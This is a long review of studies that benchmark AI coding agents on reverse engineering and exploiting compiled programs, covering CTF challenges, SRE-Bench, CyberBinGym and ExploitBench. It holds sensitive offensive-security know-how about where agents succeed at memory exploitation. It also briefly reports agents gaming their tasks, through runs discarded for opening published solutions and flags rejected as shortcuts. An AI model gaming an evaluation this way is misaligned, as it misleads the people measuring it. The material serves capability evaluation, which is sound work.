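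*Over-trust in observations* means treating a tool's output or an early guess as fact, as with the decoy function in Jormugandr. *Training bias* means expecting a program to follow patterns common in training data, such as a well-known cipher or the usual output of a compiler.

Across all agents and tool settings, 41 combinations of agent and challenge ended in failure. The researchers labeled 26 of these failures as plan persistence, 16 as context limitation, 13 as over-trust and 7 as training bias (many have two labels). These labels suggest that agents more often managed a long investigation poorly than misread the code. The two problems can be hard to separate, though. An agent may stick to a bad plan because it doesn't understand the program well enough to think of another.

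Models often misidentified ciphers in cryptographic code. When a cipher was unfamiliar, they tended to name a famous one that it resembled, and GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered "AES" 306 times. The average score ranged from 92 points on RC4, a simple and famous cipher, to 13 on the obscure SC2000. Experts who read some of the logs noticed that human analysts consider several candidates for longer than the models do and are quicker to work around an obstacle, for example by recovering the flag without identifying the cipher.

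Reveree gives the strongest evidence that agents lack comprehension. Benkraouda and colleagues ran nine models on 88 rev challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from the New York contest, and measured how far each run got using the eight-step breakdown of a rev task. Scripts check the steps that leave a trace, such as running a disassembler. A language model judges the steps that involve understanding, without seeing whether the run succeeded. The judge agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 judgements (88%).

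With the standard prompt, solve rates ranged from 45% for GPT-5.3 Codex to 62% for Claude Opus 4.7, apparently based on one run per challenge. GPT-5.3 Codex completed 62% of the steps, more than any other model, but solved the fewest challenges. It could run the tools and write scripts but often didn't turn that work into a flag, and it gave up in 98% of its failed runs.

On hard challenges, the agents generally exposed the program's structure but stalled at steps that required understanding it. GPT-5.3 Codex, when told to persist, and the other models, when given more money or turns, solved only 10% to 15% of the challenges they had failed. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents were limited by competence rather than resources.

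That conclusion may be too strong, because it rests on results from a single scaffold, D-CIPHER. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in different scaffolds. On 48 of their hardest challenges, it recovered 52% of the flags in Codex, 40% in their own scaffold and 33% in D-CIPHER. (They give the number of attempts as one in the text and three in a table.) In one case, GPT-5.4 suspected the right part of a cipher in both Codex and their scaffold. In Codex it then printed intermediate values until it found its mistake, which it did not do in the other scaffold. A model can therefore appear to comprehend code better just because its scaffold makes hypotheses easier to check.

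The prompt also affected solve rates in Reveree. On the New York challenges, GPT-5.4's solve rate rose from 34% to 46% when the prompt made it write down its reasoning before each action. Other models gained less, and raising the reasoning effort sometimes made results worse.

Memorised answers probably don't explain most of these solves. Models could produce picoCTF flags from the challenge descriptions alone but showed little sign of having memorised the New York flags. When the researchers renamed or reworded challenges without changing their difficulty, the models still solved most of the ones they had solved before. The four models studied most closely solved 82% to 93% of the picoCTF challenges with the standard prompt, but only 28% to 48% of the New York ones, where memory helped least.

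### Small programs that resist analysis

Programmers can deliberately make even a short program hard to read. Nishizaka and colleagues sort the protections they use into three kinds. Concealment hides the code or blocks analysis tools, for example by keeping the code compressed until it runs or by shutting the program down when a debugger is attached. Complication makes the code more tangled than its task requires. Misdirection plants false clues. The table below counts the successes for each kind. Each challenge counts five times: twice for Claude Code, twice for Codex and once for ChatGPT.

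| Protection | Challenges | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Concealment only | 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Complication only | 11 | 41 of 55 (75%) |
| Misdirection only | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Two or three kinds combined | 6 | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The agents could usually deal with one kind of protection at a time. They extracted compressed code from memory after the program unpacked it, and they edited out a check for debuggers. Combined protections stopped them almost completely.

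Some of this is because combined protections are hard for people too, but layered protection seems to hurt agents more. The agents succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts on the four complication-only challenges that fewer than 3% of teams had solved. They succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts on four challenges with combined protections, which 3% to 5% of teams had solved. This comparison is rough because the teams' solve rates come from different contests.

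*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) separates the protections more cleanly by using 12 generated programs of 17 to 54 source lines, each built around one mechanism. An agent has five minutes and up to three submissions within a single run, whereas in the other studies each chance is a separate attempt.

| Mechanism | Programs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple password or serial-number check in C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
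| Weak cryptography | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Custom virtual machine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data decrypted while the program runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Debugger and timing checks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading branches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Checksum with lookup tables | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial-number check in Go | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial-number check in Rust | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 12 | 11 (92%) | 7 (58%) | 5 (42%) |

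The last two mechanisms involve no deliberate protection. Every model solved the C version of a serial-number check, which compiles to 14 kilobytes. The Rust and Go versions have about as little source code, but their compilers add so much supporting code that the files are roughly 27 and 86 times as large, respectively. Only GPT-5.5 solved the Go version, and no model solved the Rust one. An agent evidently has to find the few lines that matter first, and that search can use up the entire five-minute limit.

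On eight public programs written by hobbyists, the same models solved three, two and one respectively. Across both sets, all 31 failed runs ended without a submission, and every submission was correct. The time limit was so short that the scores depend on speed as well as ability. Nishizaka and colleagues recorded many solves that took more than half an hour.

CREBench has three difficulty levels. The compiler doesn't optimise the program at the easiest level but optimises it heavily at the next. Every model scored lower there, partly because the models found it harder to follow how the program builds its key. At the hardest level, the program also hides the numerical tables that identify many ciphers and restores them only when it runs. This lowered scores most on naming the cipher. A conventional tool that searches for such tables recognised 20 of the 48 ciphers at each of the first two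 levels and one at the last. The models therefore struggled at the last level partly because they had lost a familiar clue, although the cipher itself was unchanged.

### Large programs

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on much larger programs. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They wrote its 19 programs from scratch so that no model could have seen them, and the work took experts more than 5,000 hours. The programs average about 16,900 lines of source code, compared with 526 for CREBench by the same researchers' count. They include network programs, games, file compressors, simulated malware and firmware for an invented chip.

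The researchers compiled 16 of the programs in 16 ways each, half of them with added protection. Six firmware files, which have their own protections, bring the total to 262 binaries. Each comes with six tasks that software can grade. For a game, the agent has to trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in ordinary play. For a compressor, it has to write the missing decompressor and restore six increasingly difficult files exactly.

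A typical contest challenge has one check to find and reverse. Here the agent has to work out which of many subsystems matter, then combine facts from several of them. The task also contains decoys, including ordinary game functions that use the same kinds of unusual calculation as the hidden ones.

The table shows six of the eight models in the public test. Each model had one run per binary, limited to 500 steps and six hours. The percentages exclude runs that produced no gradable result, mostly because the model refused the task or ran out of room for text.

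| Model | Graded runs, of 262 | Share of tasks completed | All six tasks completed | No task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 92.4% | 82.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 61.4% | 31.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 43.0% | 26.9% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 31.8% | 12.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 17.0% | 3.8% | 56.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 3.4% | 0% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 programs in CrackMeBench but fully solved only 10 of the 262 binaries in SRE Bench. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 149 of the 262, which is 57% of the whole set but 82% of its graded runs. Its score depends on how one counts its frequent refusals on safety grounds. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the benchmark's public results page, counts ungraded runs as zero.

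Partial scores show that agents often understood much of a program even when they didn't complete every task. According to Vals AI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 3.5 of the 6 tasks on games but never all six. Every model had the same tools, and nearly every run used a disassembler and decompiler regardless of score, so access to tools doesn't explain the differences between models.

Spence and colleagues tested the effect of size with three unprotected compressors and found that neither newness alone nor size in familiar code made a program hard. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved every build of a new 1,100-line compressor in about seven minutes or less. They also solved every build of a well-known public compressor in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines, presumably because the models recognised most of the code. On the full-sized new compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of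 eight builds and GPT-5.5 solved three. These runs took more than an hour and a half on average and cost roughly 9 to 35 times as much.

Strong agents' way of reading code is also harder to apply to large programs. In the study by Doria and colleagues, human analysts kept returning to functions they had already read, while the strongest agents jumped around the program, collected code broadly and rarely looked back. This works as long as everything fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers checked 4,000 real programs against a window of a million tokens. The decompiled code was too long for 2% to 39% of them, depending on the group of programs, and disassembly takes up about twice as much space.

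Spence and colleagues infer from their results that skill with source code doesn't necessarily carry over to binaries. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they never gave the agents the source code for the same 19 programs. Finding six undocumented behaviours in a 20,000-line game might also be hard with the source code.

The effect of removing function names from a binary depends on the model. On unprotected programs, the four weakest models lost between 50% and 71% of their score when the names were removed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra lost nothing. If unlabelled code were agents' main difficulty, restoring the names should have helped all of them substantially, but it helps only the weaker models that much and no longer helps the best one.

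Optimisation barely affected the four strongest models, but weaker ones lost 17% to 41%. It hurt every model tested on CREBench, and those models were mostly older.

### Large programs with protection

Protection had a much larger effect than names or optimisation. The toolkit for SRE-Bench encrypts a program in small pieces, and some versions decrypt each piece only when the program needs it. The decryption keys depend on measurements of the program and the environment it runs in. If an analyst attaches a debugger or changes an instruction, the key is wrong and the program fails with no sign of the cause. Agents can't edit out this protection as they did the debugger check in a contest challenge, because it has no yes-or-no test to remove.

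The next comparison uses the same build and adds only protection. Claude Fable 5.1's average fell from 5.33 of 6 tasks to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 4.69 to 2.50. No weaker model averaged more than 0.33 with protection. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but each point cost about one and a half times as much as on unprotected programs.

Fable was the second-best model on the unprotected versions, so its performance collapsed on the protected ones because it couldn't get past the protection, not because it couldn't read the code. A low score on a protected binary may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model reads unprotected machine code.

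The limits of the test also lowered scores. OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their models in their own coding agents, without safeguards or a spending cap. In those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 56% of all 262 binaries on a single attempt, up from 31.5% of graded runs in the public test. Its reasoning setting made an even bigger difference, since it solved only 6% at medium effort. GPT-6 Astra solved 88% on a single attempt and 99% within four. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 82% and 98%.

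Spence and colleagues caution that four attempts help only if someone can tell which answer is right. On 69 binaries, some of GPT-6 Astra's attempts were correct and others were incorrect. Telling them apart is a serious problem for an analyst studying unknown malware, but less of one in a CTF, where the organisers' server confirms a correct flag.

### Which of these conditions apply to pwn

A typical pwn target is a small C program like puffin, without heavy protection against analysis, because the challenge author wants players to spend their time on the attack. The stack canaries and address randomisation in such a target are often called protections too, but they obstruct the exploit and leave the code readable. If a current agent fails on an ordinary pwn challenge, it is therefore unlikely to have failed because it couldn't read the program. This fits Fujiwara and colleagues' finding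 that their agents identified nearly every flaw.

Pwn binaries can be hard to reverse engineer. Many are stripped, which still hinders weaker models. Some challenges put a custom virtual machine in front of the flaw or use a target written in Rust or C++, and a few target a kernel or browser, which can run to millions of lines of code. Kernels and browsers are often open source, so an agent may have the source code or already know it.

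Pwn and the rev tests share the difficulty of working with a running program, which Chen and colleagues call a relative weakness of current models. Across 9,605 attempts on CREBench, runs that never used the debugger averaged 33 points, and those that used it eight or more times averaged 13. The debugger probably didn't cause the low scores. In successful runs, agents typically used it to confirm one specific value, while in failed ones they kept setting breakpoints and rerunning the program without getting closer to an answer.

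An agent can often solve a reverse engineering challenge without dynamic analysis, and Doria and colleagues allowed no debugger. Binary exploitation challenges usually require dynamic analysis because the agent needs to leak an address.

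## Where agents fail when exploiting a compiled CTF program

By early 2026, agents could find the flaw in almost any contest-sized pwn target, yet they still failed about half of these challenges. Fujiwara and colleagues found this by having experts read the logs of failed runs and mark how far each one got. Most failures came after the agent had triggered the flaw, when it needed to learn where things were in memory. This is the most direct evidence that reverse engineering isn't the main obstacle in pwn, but it is limited because the study didn't also test agents on the same challenges with source code.

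### How far the agents got

The study tested two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.3, on 28 challenges from 11 public contests held between September 2025 and March 2026. Both models' training data ended before these contests, so they are unlikely to have seen the programs or their solutions. Newer models have since overtaken both.

Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts at each challenge. It worked in one container and could reach the target only over a network, so it had to attack a live service. The flag was random, which ruled out memorised answers. Both agents received the same instructions, including a recommended workflow, and the researchers discarded any run that broke the rules, for example by opening a published solution.

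Two evaluators, each with at least five years' experience in binary exploitation, independently marked the last stage each failed run completed. They settled disagreements by discussion. In the table below, a challenge counts towards a stage if at least one of the agent's runs reached it. Each cell gives Claude Code's result first, then Codex's.

| Target | Challenges | Found the flaw | Triggered it | Leaked an address | Built a primitive | Solved |
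|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Heap exploitation | 7 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| Operating system kernel | 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| JavaScript engine | 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Virtual machine escape | 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| All | 28 | 27 / 26 | 26 / 26 | 15 / 18 | 12 / 19 | 11 / 16 |

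The heap is the region of memory from which a program requests space as it runs. The paper labels the heap challenges a subset of the ordinary programs, but its totals add up only if the seven heap challenges are separate from the other ten.

Claude Code solved 11 challenges (39%) and Codex solved 16 (57%). Both triggered the flaw in 26, but Claude Code leaked an address in only 15 of them and Codex in 18. Agents that leaked an address usually solved the challenge. Claude Code did so in 11 of 15 cases (73%) and Codex in 16 of 18 (89%). Codex has more primitives than leaks because in at least one heap challenge it gained a primitive, meaning some control over memory, without first leaking an address.

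The address leak was the dominant bottleneck overall, as Fujiwara and colleagues say, but the agents had almost no trouble with it on the ten ordinary programs. Claude Code leaked an address in all nine of those where it had triggered the vulnerability, and Codex did so in nine of ten. On the other 18 challenges, Claude Code managed 6 of 17 and Codex 9 of 16. The agents evidently knew how to leak an address but struggled to do it where memory was harder to predict or observe.

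The researchers' poster also states that bug and target types don't matter, which is hard to reconcile with the heap results. Claude Code exploited 0 of 7 heap challenges and 7 of 10 ordinary programs, while Codex exploited 2 of 7 and 9 of 10. If heap challenges were no harder for agents than ordinary programs, a split as uneven as Claude Code's would occur about one time in 100, and one like Codex's about one time in 30. The claim is more plausible for bug types, since the agents exploited several.

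The smaller categories support much weaker conclusions. Neither agent solved any of the three JavaScript engine challenges, but an agent with a true solve rate of 70% would fail three in a row about 3% of the time. The kernel results are more surprising, because the agents solved at least half of those challenges even though kernel exploitation has a reputation for being difficult. In every kernel challenge where an agent leaked an address, it also got the flag.

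These results depend on which contests the researchers chose. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a contestant's account of that year's BSidesSF contest, reports that Claude Code and Codex could solve everything, including tough binary exploitation, except a few challenges based on searching public information. The pwn solve rates of 39% and 57% apply only to these 28 challenges under these limits, and an easier contest would have produced much higher rates.

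### Skipped stages and damaged memory

Two patterns dominated the failed runs, although Fujiwara and colleagues don't count how many runs fit each.

In the first, the agent tries to go straight from the flaw to the final goal. One challenge used QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, built so that its code sits at a different address on each run. Codex gained control of where the program would jump next, but it had skipped the address leak, so it had no valid address to use and each attempt crashed. It then had to redesign the attack from the beginning and ran out of time.

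Codex understood the flaw well enough to take control of the program, but it didn't plan its steps in the right order. A human player would normally check which protections are on, see that addresses are random, and look for an address leak before deciding how to use the flaw. The agents' instructions already recommended a workflow, so a general reminder apparently isn't enough to prevent this mistake.

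The second pattern explains more of the heap failures. A program's memory allocator, the code that hands out heap space, keeps its records in the memory it manages. Triggering a flaw can silently damage those records. The program keeps running, and a later step fails because of the earlier damage.

In one such challenge, a background thread wrote encrypted data to memory that the program had already freed. Claude Code triggered this flaw correctly, but the write also corrupted the allocator's list of free blocks, so every later attempt to leak an address or build an exploit primitive failed. The agent never recognised the cause and kept retrying the same approach. Agents also tend to persist with failing plans on reverse-engineering challenges, but there the evidence against the plan is usually in the file, whereas here it was in memory that the agent didn't inspect.

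*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) similarly reports that agents fail more often when heap layout or timing keeps them from seeing their progress.

Fujiwara and colleagues propose two changes to the scaffold to address both patterns, but haven't tested either. The first would split an attack into sub-goals and check that each has succeeded before the agent moves on. The second would show the agent the allocator's records after each step. A debugger can already show most of this information, so the second change would help mainly if agents don't look at it or can't interpret it.

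Ordinary tool errors seem to have mattered less. Claude Code sometimes invented file paths for decompiler scripts, and Codex tried to run programs that weren't installed. Fujiwara and colleagues found no link between either error and the number of tools mentioned in the prompt.

### More time and a record of past failures

The researchers then reran the unsolved challenges with two hours per attempt instead of one. Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 (57%) and Codex's from 16 to 23 (82%). The hardest heap and kernel challenges remained unsolved.

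The extra hour may not explain all 12 new solves, because the agents also got extra tries. If each had three more attempts and the longer limit made no difference, Claude Code would have needed a success rate of only about 11% per attempt to solve five of its 17 unsolved challenges. Codex would have needed about 25% to solve seven of its 12, and at that rate it would probably have solved many of them earlier. Retries could therefore account for much of Claude Code's gain, while the extra time probably helped Codex. A rerun at the original one-hour limit would have separated the two effects.

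These totals also weaken the study's conclusion that address randomisation remains an effective barrier to AI agents even with a larger time budget. Randomisation slowed the agents down, but with two hours per attempt, Codex solved all but five of the 28 challenges.

In a second follow-up, the researchers gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges. The success rate per attempt across both agents rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five new challenges. The researchers attribute this to corrected strategy, which fits the failure patterns, since an agent that can see that it skipped the leak or retried a broken step for half an hour has a reason to try something else.

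That is a large effect for a simple change, but the comparison probably overstates it. A 2% success rate is about one success in 48 attempts, and choosing challenges for their difficulty almost guarantees a low starting rate. The researchers report no control in which the agents retried the same eight challenges without the logs. The logs also contain hours of earlier work, including what the agent had learned about the program, so some of the benefit may have come from not having to repeat the reverse engineering. Still, luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 2% to 26%.

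Neither follow-up changed the model or the challenges. The original scores of 39% and 57% therefore measured what these models could do in three separate one-hour attempts, each starting from scratch. At least for Codex, that was well below the most the model could do. A benchmark that gives agents less time than this, or no memory between attempts, will understate pwn ability even if its decompiler and debugger work perfectly.

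Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, studied budgets in more detail on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with a limit of 2,000 turns. Left alone, the agents chose to stop in more than 92% of runs. When the scaffold told them to continue, and summarized their history when it grew too long, they reached an average of about 5 of the benchmark's 16 steps instead of 3. Most of the benefit came early. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained an average of 1.57 steps between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

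How an agent records its failures may matter as much as whether it records them. Kang and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their summaries that a step was impossible. DeepSeek's model later achieved that step 10.6% of the time in runs where it had written this, compared with 21.8% in runs where it had not. Part of this gap may reflect runs that were already going badly. But the researchers then changed the scaffold to list these verdicts as unproven in the summaries, and to restart an agent from a fresh summary if it kept stopping. After these changes, MiMo's score over three runs rose from 53% to 67% of the steps on the 21 flaws that a stronger model had fully exploited.

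The raw logs that Fujiwara and colleagues supplied may have helped partly because they let the agent judge for itself why an attempt had failed, whereas a summary can pass on a mistaken conclusion.

### Stage scores for older and weaker models

Models from 2024 had more trouble with the early stages. In *PwnGPT*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) split each of 19 public pwn challenges into four tests. The model first had to interpret basic facts about the file and its protections, then find the flaw in decompiled code. In the third test, it had to plan an attack using relevant functions and other details that experts had picked out. The fourth measured whether it could turn its own plan into code, even if the plan was wrong.

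| Test (19 challenges) | Qwen-Plus | Qwen-Max | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the file and its protections | 17 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Find the flaw | 12 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Plan the attack | 9 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Write the code | 13 | 10 | 17 | 15 |

Experts supplied what the model needed for the planning test, so a failure there can't be explained by not finding the flaw. GPT-4o still planned a workable attack for only 9 of 19 challenges (47%). Planning was the weakest stage for all four models, and none of them could plan a workable attack for either of the two heap challenges. Much stronger models still had the same weakness in 2026, on harder challenges.

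The models also had trouble finding the flaw, partly because two of the decompiled files were too long for any of them to process. That alone could account for both of o1-preview's misses.

Peng and colleagues then built a system, also called PwnGPT, that extracts the important functions from the decompiled code, asks the model for an exploit, runs it and sends any errors back. Given only the whole decompiled file, o1-preview produced a workable exploit for 5 of the 19 challenges (26%). With PwnGPT, it produced 11 (58%), and GPT-4o went from 4 to 7. The feedback step contributed little. In 30 attempts to repair failed exploits by Qwen-Plus, it got three broken scripts to run but never made an unworkable attack workable. Most of the gain probably came from giving the model less code to read and a clearer prompt.

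These totals overstate the number of working exploits. The five experts who judged the exploits agreed to overlook certain errors, including wrong distances between items on the stack, the region of memory that holds a function's local data. An exploit with a wrong distance doesn't work. The researchers overlooked these errors because they were so common, and attributed them to the models not truly understanding the state of memory. PwnGPT had no debugger, which would have let it measure the distances instead of guessing them.

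*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) also found that GPT-4-era models often made errors about memory layout and addresses when they attempted rewritten versions of five software security labs.

Four open-weight models solved only easy challenges in exploiting compiled programs, even with ten 15-minute attempts each. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives their results on 12 private challenges, of which five were easy, five medium and two hard. Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's Code World Model solved one challenge each, and Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b solved two each. The same models solved between 7 and 11 of the 40 Cybench tasks under the same limits.

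Meta gives no stage counts, but the failures it lists resemble those of the stronger agents. The models lost track of attacks with many steps and used the debugger too little, so they guessed. They also couldn't go beyond widely documented techniques. Meta gave them only a command line and Python, and acknowledges that richer tools might have raised the scores. It doesn't think the 15-minute limit made much difference, because successful runs usually finished well before then. The results from Fujiwara and colleagues cast doubt on that reasoning for harder challenges, where an agent may need an hour or more to succeed.

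### Would source code have helped?

Claude Code and Codex each failed to find and trigger the flaw in only 2 of the 28 challenges. If source code helped only with these stages, it could have added at most two solves per agent. If it had let each agent trigger both remaining flaws, it would have added about one solve, given how often the agents turned triggered flaws into flags. On these assumptions, reverse engineering was a minor obstacle.

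The assumptions may be too strict, however. Reading a compiled program takes time, and the agents ran under a time limit that seems to have kept Codex from solving several challenges. An agent that spent 20 minutes of its hour working out what the program did could have spent them on the leak if it had the source code. An agent can therefore find nearly every flaw and still fail challenges because reverse engineering took too much of its time. Fujiwara and colleagues don't report how long each stage took.

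Finding a flaw also requires less understanding than exploiting it. An agent may recognise a familiar kind of overflow in decompiled code without knowing exactly what lies beyond the end of the buffer. The evaluators would rightly mark the flaw as found, but the agent's misreading of the memory layout would cause its leak to fail two stages later.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models*, came closest to testing the effect of readability in pwn programs. They decompiled 108 pwn binaries and made a second version of each by hand, restoring data structures, renaming variables and noting the sizes of global variables. In one note-taking program, the decompiler had shown a single list of records as three unrelated variables. Restoring the list made it easier to see that the program accepted names of up to 21 characters,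 although each record had room for only 16.

Several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, were better at spotting flaws in the cleaned-up code, which is good evidence that unreadable code held models back in 2023. But Gao and colleagues tested only detection, and agents now detect nearly every flaw in programs of this size. It is unclear whether cleaner code would still help with the later stages.

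The 28 challenges also may not all have been binary-only. Fujiwara and colleagues describe each target as a vulnerable binary but don't say whether any came with source code. The kernel and JavaScript engine targets may have been based on open-source projects that the agents could read or already knew. If so, the high discovery rate partly reflects skill with source code, and the agents' failures on those targets are even harder to blame on compilation.

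Contest programs are small, and the researchers warn that finding the flaw could become the bottleneck in larger software. Finding it may take more of the effort there, but the later stages remain difficult. Wijayadi and colleagues found that Codex with GPT-5.6 identified the flaw in 88% of stripped real-world programs and exploited 20%.

For the JavaScript engines, *ExploitBench* partly substitutes for the missing source-code version, since it supplies the engine's full source code as well as the patch. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models it covered routinely reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 gained control of the program's execution, and on only one of 41 flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, with the same files and the same 300-turn limit, ran code of its own choosing on 18.

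## Real software with and without its source code

On real programs, the newest agents trigger known flaws in stripped binaries about as often as their immediate predecessors did with source code. With or without source, they exploit only a minority of those flaws. No published experiment appears to have tested one agent on the same real-world bug both with and without source, so this comparison relies on separate benchmarks that draw on largely the same collection of flaws.

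### Two benchmarks from one collection

OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, tests open-source software by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs and recording the crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) turns 1,507 of these findings, from 188 projects, into tasks for agents. The agent gets a description of the flaw, usually one or two sentences long, and the source code from before the flaw was fixed, typically about 390,000 lines. It also gets a compiled copy to test its ideas on. It must write a trigger, an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Both versions contain sanitizers, checks the compiler adds to stop a program and print a report when it misuses memory.

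The best of the first CyberGym scores, from 2025, was GPT-5's 22% on a sample of 300 tasks. By mid-2026 several models had passed 80%, and Anthropic had dropped the benchmark from its system cards because it no longer distinguished between strong models.

For CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues started from CyberGym tasks and the archives behind them. They rebuilt the flawed and fixed versions of each program, stripped both, and removed the sanitizers, which would have shown an agent where memory errors were likely. This worked for 604 pairs of programs, and they chose 100 tasks in 53 projects from these. The median program has about 2,800 functions. The agent gets both versions, a decompiler, a debugger and network access to a live copy of the flawed program. It gets no source code, description or example trigger.

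The benchmark scores triggers and exploits separately. A trigger must cause the expected failure in a hidden copy of the old version that still has its sanitizers, and it must not cause any failure in the fixed version. An exploit must make the live program reveal a protected flag, but it may use any flaw in the program, even one that the patch didn't fix. The researchers read the logs and rejected flags that agents had obtained through shortcuts.

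### Results on stripped binaries

Each agent attempted all 100 tasks once, with a limit of 1,000 calls to the model per task. The developers had switched off their safeguards for the test.

| Agent | Triggered | Exploited | Average cost | Average time | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 | 2.1 hours | 286 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 | 1.3 hours | 116 |
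| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 | 5.8 hours | 487 |

Finding the flaw evidently wasn't the main obstacle for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, even though these programs are much larger than a CTF challenge. Codex triggered the intended flaw in 88 tasks but exploited only 18 of them. It exploited two other tasks without triggering the intended flaw.

Some of the remaining tasks may be impossible to exploit, since many memory errors can only crash a program. The 22 tasks, out of 100, that at least one agent exploited are therefore a fairer test. Claude only crashed the program in 13 of them and Kimi in 17. Codex did so in only 2, but the group consists largely of tasks it exploited. In most of these tasks, then, Claude and Kimi understood the binary well enough to trigger a flaw but did not exploit the program.

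In one task, on the data library Apache Arrow, all three agents produced the same kind of crash but differed in what they did with it. Claude decided that the flaw only let it read memory and never got the flag. Kimi found a way to overwrite memory but couldn't find anything useful to overwrite. Codex changed the structure of its input until the flaw gave it a limited write, then followed the corrupted data through the program until it could take control.

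More reverse engineering didn't produce more exploits. Kimi made about 21,900 tool calls for binary analysis, nearly twice as many as Codex and five times as many as Claude, and used the debugger most. Claude made the fewest model calls, averaging 12% of its limit, so its 6% may partly reflect a tendency to stop early. Stopping early probably doesn't fully explain the result, because prompting Opus 5 to continue on ExploitBench raised its average score only slightly.

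Codex could also trigger and exploit flaws in larger, more complex programs. Wijayadi and colleagues graded tasks by how hard the program, the flaw and the patch were to analyse. Codex triggered the flaw in 19 of the 20 simplest tasks and 34 of the 40 most complex. It exploited the flaw in 3 of the simplest (15%) and 11 of the most complex (28%). The researchers suggest that a larger program may give an attacker more to work with after the first crash, though the groups of tasks are too small to establish this.

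The type of flaw seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of reading the code. Codex exploited 8 of 15 tasks involving invalid pointers, but only 4 of 40 involving reads or writes outside a block of memory. It triggered all ten flaws in which a program wrongly releases memory, but exploited only one. Since Codex could trigger these flaws, unreadable code was probably not the main obstacle to exploiting them.

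### Changing the information and the effort

The researchers repeated parts of the test under different conditions. The table gives the number of successes before and after each change.

| Change | Agent | Tasks | Triggered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the patched binary | Codex | 20 | 11 → 18 | 2 → 5 |
| Add a description of the flaw | Codex | 50 | 45 → 43 | 12 → 10 |
| Add a description of the flaw | Kimi | 50 | 32 → 35 | 0 → 1 |
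| Raise reasoning from none to maximum | Codex | 20 | 6 → 18 | 0 → 5 |
| Add standard protections | Codex | 20 | 18 → 15 | 20 → 2 |

An agent that also has the patched binary can compare the two versions to see which functions the fix changed, and can check that its input crashes only the old version. In one network program, the comparison showed that the fix recalculated a pointer after a block of memory had moved. Codex found the outdated pointer in the old version and exploited it. Without the patched binary, it did not get past a broad search of the program.

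Codex with GPT-5.6 also reviewed the logs of all 26 successful exploits in the main test. It judged that the patch had pointed directly to the exploited flaw in 17 cases. In 7 others, it judged that the patch had influenced the search less directly, for instance by leading the agent to a bug that the agent abandoned as too weak in favor of another. It found no clear connection in the remaining two. This review shows that agents used the patch, but not whether they would have succeeded without it.

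Descriptions made little difference once the agent had both versions. Codex did slightly worse with them, though this is probably noise. The description did help Kimi produce its only exploit, which took 2.6 hours and cost $9. Without it, Kimi spent 10.7 hours and $56 on the same task and never triggered the flaw.

The benefit of the patched binary is less certain than it looks in the table, because results varied so much between runs. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks. An average run triggered 68% of the flaws and exploited 12%. Codex triggered 18 flaws (90%) and exploited 5 (25%) in at least one of its three runs. The table's single run with the patched binary has the same totals. The paper doesn't state whether the two experiments used the same tasks. If the tasks were the same, and the run in the table is one of the three, the other two averaged 11.5 triggers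 and one exploit, no better than the run without the patch. The gain from the patched binary could then be mostly luck, while the gain from more reasoning would look smaller but wouldn't disappear.

### The effect of standard protections

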